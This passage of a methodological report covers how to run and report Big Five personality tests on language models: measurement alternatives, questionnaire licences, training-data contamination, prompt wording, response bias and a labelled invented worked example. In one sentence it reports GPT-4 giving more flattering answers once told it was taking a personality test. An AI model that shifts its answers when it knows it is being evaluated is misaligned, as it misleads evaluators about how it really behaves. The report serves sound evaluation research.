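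| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Open answers scored by a judge | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation method's scores varied least for every trait, but its averages could still be wrong. It gave Llama-3-8B a neuroticism score of 32, while the judge gave the model's open answers 12. The method assumes that neutral behaviour lies on a straight line between the two prompted extremes and that the judge's score rises evenly along that line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on that line.

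The tests covered only three small open models, and the method needs access to activations, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models. The method also uses the same five traits, so if those describe models badly, measuring them inside the model won't help.

### Measures designed for models

Some researchers no longer assume that models have human traits. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked instead whether models differ in stable ways that go beyond a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Wulff also worked on the study that traced most Big Five differences between models to such habits.

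Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. Each model gave every rating five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. The analysis split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-and-word combination + noise.

The "word" part is the pattern all the models share, such as rating "explosion" as more exciting than "carpet". The "model" part is each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. The combination covers what those two parts leave unexplained, such as one model rating "carpet" as unusually exciting even after allowing for that tendency.

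These combinations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 as from those of other models. The 16.9% can't be compared with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found for Big Five scores, because it describes reactions to single words, not average trait scores.

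This is better evidence of individual character than most questionnaires provide, because the design separates character from response bias. But the result is hard to use, because thousands of small differences in word ratings have no everyday name, such as "agreeable", that a developer could give customers. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context and whether they predict a model's behavior.

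Contreras's questionnaire about chatbot habits is easier to understand, since an evaluator knows what it means for a model to be guarded or verbose. Its scores can't be compared with published human scores, but this matters little if those comparisons were never valid. However, its scores barely matched people's ratings of the models' replies, and questions about one specific behaviour have reliably predicted that behaviour in only a few models.

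### The alternatives side by side

The table compares the frameworks first, then the formats and the measures designed for models.

| Framework or format | What it measures | Main evidence in models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO | Six traits, including honesty–humility | Factor analysis did not recover the six traits in two GPT models | Many honesty items concern money and theft |
| Short Dark Triad | Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy | Scores rise after training on dark traits | The three traits rise together |
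| 16PF | Sixteen narrower traits | Very stable across runs in 22 models | Tested with only one prompt wording, in Russian |
| MMPI-2 | Clinical problems, with checks on the answers | The checks caught one-sided and inconsistent answers | Scores come from assigned roles and have no human comparison |
| Forced-choice Big Five | Relative strength of the five traits | Rankings mostly survive reordering in six models | Says little about overall trait levels |
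| TRAIT | Choices in 8,000 scenarios | Refusals of Big Five questions fall from 54% to 3% | Good advice can look like a trait |
| LMLPA | Open self-descriptions, scored by another model | Less sensitive to option order than the BFI | Finds four components instead of five traits |
| Activation-based scores | Position between two prompted extremes | Smallest spread across prompts in three small models | Needs access to activations and can disagree with written answers |
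| Word judgements | Reactions to words that are specific to one model | 16.9% of variance, separate from response bias | No familiar traits or known link to behaviour |
| Chatbot questionnaire | Five chatbot habits | The same factors appear in both halves of the data | Scores barely match people's ratings of replies |

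## How should a Big Five test of a model be run and reported?

An evaluator should choose a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Each item should be put in a new conversation and repeated with different wordings and with the answer scale in both directions. The evaluator should report the forward and reverse means along with the trait score. The results can show how a model answers questions about itself and whether those answers change with a persona prompt or between two versions of the model, but they can't replace a test of behaviour.

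### What the test is for

An evaluator who wants to describe a model's default answers should leave out any persona and keep the system prompt that users will get. The results apply only to the question format used. Contreras asked 25 models about the same chatbot habits, using both statements to rate and scenarios with four options. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

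The best-supported use of a Big Five test is to check whether a model has taken on a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues found that when they prompted large instruction-tuned models to show a trait, it appeared in both the questionnaire answers and the posts the models wrote. The evaluator can run the test with no persona, with the trait set low and with it set high, and see how much the score changes. The evaluator should also check some ordinary output, because Yang and colleagues found that a persona usually brings a model's answers closer to the requested level than it brings the model's decisions.

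To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator should run identical prompts on both and subtract the scores wording by wording, so that any effect a wording has on both versions cancels out. The mean raw ratings on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items help distinguish a change in the trait score from a change in how readily the model agrees. If both means rise by 0.4, the new version agrees more with items of both kinds and its trait score is the same. If the forward mean rises by 0.4 and the reverse mean falls by 0.4, the trait score has risen by 0.4.

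The evidence doesn't support using the scores to predict behaviour. Contreras's confidence interval for the average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings had an upper limit of 0.18, which rules out even a moderate average correlation. Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on rated samples of its behaviour.

### Questionnaires, licences and prices

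The BFI-2 is a sensible default because all its scales are balanced. Colby College recommends the full 60 items over the 30-item and 15-item forms, which are for studies with little time or tired respondents, and neither problem arises with a model.

The licence matters because the evaluator has to copy every item into software, and other researchers need the same prompts to repeat the test.

| Questionnaire | Permitted use | Price |
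|---|---|---|
| BFI-2 | Personal and research use | Free |
| Original BFI | Noncommercial research | Free |
| IPIP scales, including the IPIP-NEO | Any use, including edited versions | Free |
| Official MBTI | Copying into software only with written permission | Licence fee, or $59.95 for one person's online test |

The terms of use for the BFI come from a guide on the University of Oregon's website. The International Personality Item Pool, whose more than 3,000 items are in the public domain, is the safer choice for a company testing its own product, because the permission for the BFI-2 doesn't mention commercial use.

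Licensing rules make the MBTI much harder to use. The Myers-Briggs Company requires people who administer its restricted tests to have certification or a relevant master's degree, and it forbids copying a test into software or a database without written permission (*Assessment Licensing, Copyright and Permissions*). Researchers also need permission to print the items in a published study, according to The Myers & Briggs Foundation, so readers may not see the full prompts.

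Buying the online test doesn't avoid these restrictions. MBTIonline's *Terms of Use* (2023) limit each account to one named user and to personal, noncommercial use, and forbid reverse-engineering the scoring. MBTIonline's *For team development* lists prices from $59.95 to $99.95 per person. At the lowest price, twenty sittings for one model would cost about $1,200, before the 10% discount that The Myers-Briggs Company typically gives qualified researchers.

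### Has the model seen the test before?

Free questionnaires and their scoring keys are easy to find online, so they were probably in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the original BFI and three other questionnaires. The table shows the BFI results. F1 measures accuracy, with 1 meaning every answer is right.

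| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 34% right | 84% right | – |
| Match each item to its trait (F1) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Pick the answer that earns a requested score (average error) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.73 |

Only the keyword task is good evidence of memory. A model that understands English can tell that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion, and Han and colleagues' prompts reminded the models to reverse the scores where necessary. In another memory test, they gave the models only the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item. GPT-5's answers scored 0.67 for similarity to the real items. The average was 0.36, barely above the 0.32 for a general description of the trait.

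The last row shows that some models can produce any score on request, but not that they adjust their answers toward a particular score in an ordinary test. Rewording the items makes exact recall less useful, though the trait each item measures will usually still be obvious. An evaluator can run the keyword test on the model being tested and report the result.

Exposure to a test during training may also affect response bias. Meyer and colleagues found an average bias of 0.30 on personality scales and 0.51 on measures of risk-taking. They suggest the difference arises because training data contain more about personality tests. A model might therefore look less biased on a famous questionnaire than on a new one.

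### Asking the questions

Each item needs a fresh conversation, and the prompt should ask for one of the options and nothing else. It shouldn't name the test, since GPT-4's answers became more flattering when Salecha and colleagues told it that it was taking a Big Five test.

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) studied which parts of a prompt affect the answers most. They gave the BFI to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each playing five personas. They wrote five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as 1–5, I–V and A–E), which made 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each item and persona. For each prompt, they recorded the model's probability for each of the five answers.

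The researchers compared two prompts by calculating the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. If every answer moves one step up the scale, the distance is 1. The average distance between prompts with the same meaning ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 across models.

In most of the models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the persona. On many items, these supposedly harmless changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. This may be partly because the personas said too little about the Big Five traits, and large commercial models may answer more consistently. Still, an evaluator who rewords only the items could miss the changes that affect the answers most. It is better to write five prompts that differ in both instruction and option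 symbols, and to choose them before seeing any scores.

The scale should also run in both directions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses two versions of each item, one with the options from high to low and one from low to high. But reversing the list doesn't always reveal a preference for a particular letter or number. When Sandhan and colleagues reversed theirs, "Strongly agree" moved to the bottom but kept the letter A, so a model that always picked A would have looked perfectly consistent. The evaluator should change what the symbols mean, so that 5 means "agree strongly" in one version and "disagree strongly" in the other.

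With four samples of each prompt, a test with the BFI-2 takes

60 items × 2 scale directions × 5 wordings × 4 samples = 2,400 calls per model.

Adding a low and a high persona for one trait triples the number of calls from 2,400 to 7,200. Han and colleagues spent about $50 on a design that implies roughly 60,000 calls. At that average price, 2,400 calls would cost about $2 and 7,200 about $6, though models that reason at length before answering cost more.

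The samples should use the temperature that users will get, because at a temperature of zero all four would be nearly identical. If the option probabilities are available, one call can replace the four samples:

expected answer = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

This reduces the total to 600 calls. Expected answers and averages over 30 runs correlated at .999 in the seven models for which Contreras could compare the two methods.

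Extra wordings are usually worth more than extra samples. If W is the variance of the trait score between wordings and S is the variance between samples of the same wording, then with w wordings and s samples of each, the standard error is about

√(W/w + S/(w × s)).

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 between wordings and 0.1 between samples of the same wording. Five wordings with four samples each give a standard error of 0.136. Ten times as many samples per wording would reduce it only to 0.134. Ten wordings with two samples each would reduce it to 0.097 with the same number of calls.

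### Why flipping the scale is not enough

Meyer and colleagues ran some of their tests with the scale flipped on every item, and the bias remained. A model that always answers 4 agrees with everything on the normal scale and disagrees with everything on the flipped one. Either way, it gives every item the same response, so its answers can still look like a consistent trait.

Meyer and colleagues suggest flipping the scale on only half the items. This might separate the bias from the trait without writing reverse-keyed items, but they had not tested it. An evaluator who has both directions for every item can try it without collecting more answers, by using the normal answers for half of each trait's items and the flipped answers for the rest. It would not cancel a preference for the word "agree", which stays with the label when the numbers change, so reverse-keyed items are still needed for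 that.

### Missing answers

The evaluator should count refusals and unusable replies for each item, and should not replace them with a neutral 3. Suppose a model averages 1.8 on nine of the twelve neuroticism items and refuses the other three. The full average could be anywhere from 1.6, if the missing scores were all 1, to 2.6, if they were all 5, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 1.8 alone.

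Refusals can also unbalance a scale. If a model refuses mostly reverse-keyed items, a simple average gives too much weight to the forward-keyed ones. Averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results restores the balance, as long as each group still has some answers.

### A small scale, scored by hand

The BFI-2's sociability facet has four items. In the version listed by EMERGE, a questionnaire catalogue at the University of California, San Diego, the answers run from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The answers below are invented. Each figure is the average of 20 answers, with four samples for each of five wordings.

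| Item | Keying | Normal scale | Flipped scale, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | Forward | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Is talkative | Forward | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tends to be quiet | Reverse | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Is sometimes shy, introverted | Reverse | 3.4 | 2.4 |

"Converted back" means that the evaluator has subtracted each flipped answer from 6, so that 5 means "agree strongly" in both columns. Reverse-scoring is a separate step. A reverse-keyed item on the flipped scale needs both subtractions, which cancel out, and omitting one would make a quiet model score as talkative.

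Over both columns, the forward mean is 4.2 and the reverse mean is 3.0. The equations for separating trait from bias then give

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.0)/2 = 3.6,

bias = (4.2 + 3.0)/2 − 3 = +0.6.

The model would have looked clearly sociable if scored only on the forward-keyed items, at 4.2, but exactly in the middle if scored only on the reverse-keyed items, at 6 − 3.0 = 3.0.

The two columns also let us separate a preference for agreeing from a preference for high numbers. The bias is +1.0 on the normal scale and +0.2 on the flipped one. If the two preferences add up, they reinforce each other on the normal scale and oppose each other on the flipped one, so the preference for agreeing is (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and the preference for high numbers is (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

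Suppose the trait scores for the five wordings were 3.2, 3.9, 3.5, 3.8 and 3.6. Their standard deviation is 0.27, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 3.9 for the average.

### Writing up the result

A careful report on this invented model could read:

> We gave Model X (version of 1 December 2026, no persona, temperature 1) the four sociability items of the BFI-2, each in a new conversation. With 5 meaning "agree strongly", it averaged 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.0 on reverse-keyed items. This gives a trait score of 3.6 and a bias towards agreement of 0.6. Across five wordings, the trait score ranged from 3.2 to 3.9. The model gave a usable answer in all 160 calls. We did not test its behaviour in conversation.

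The evaluator should also publish the prompts and raw answers so that others can score the answers differently. The report should include the test date. Meyer and colleagues give the dates they tested the commercial models and say whether reasoning was switched on.

The same data would not justify any of these claims:

- "Model X is more sociable than the average person." Nobody has shown that the items measure the same trait in people and models.
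- "Model X is more sociable than Model Y, which scored 3.4." The gap is smaller than the spread across wordings, and even a reliable gap would concern only how the two models describe themselves.
- "Model X will keep a conversation going." The test contains no conversations.
- "The scores are consistent, so the test is valid." Consistency alone doesn't show validity, as Contreras's chatbot questionnaire illustrates.
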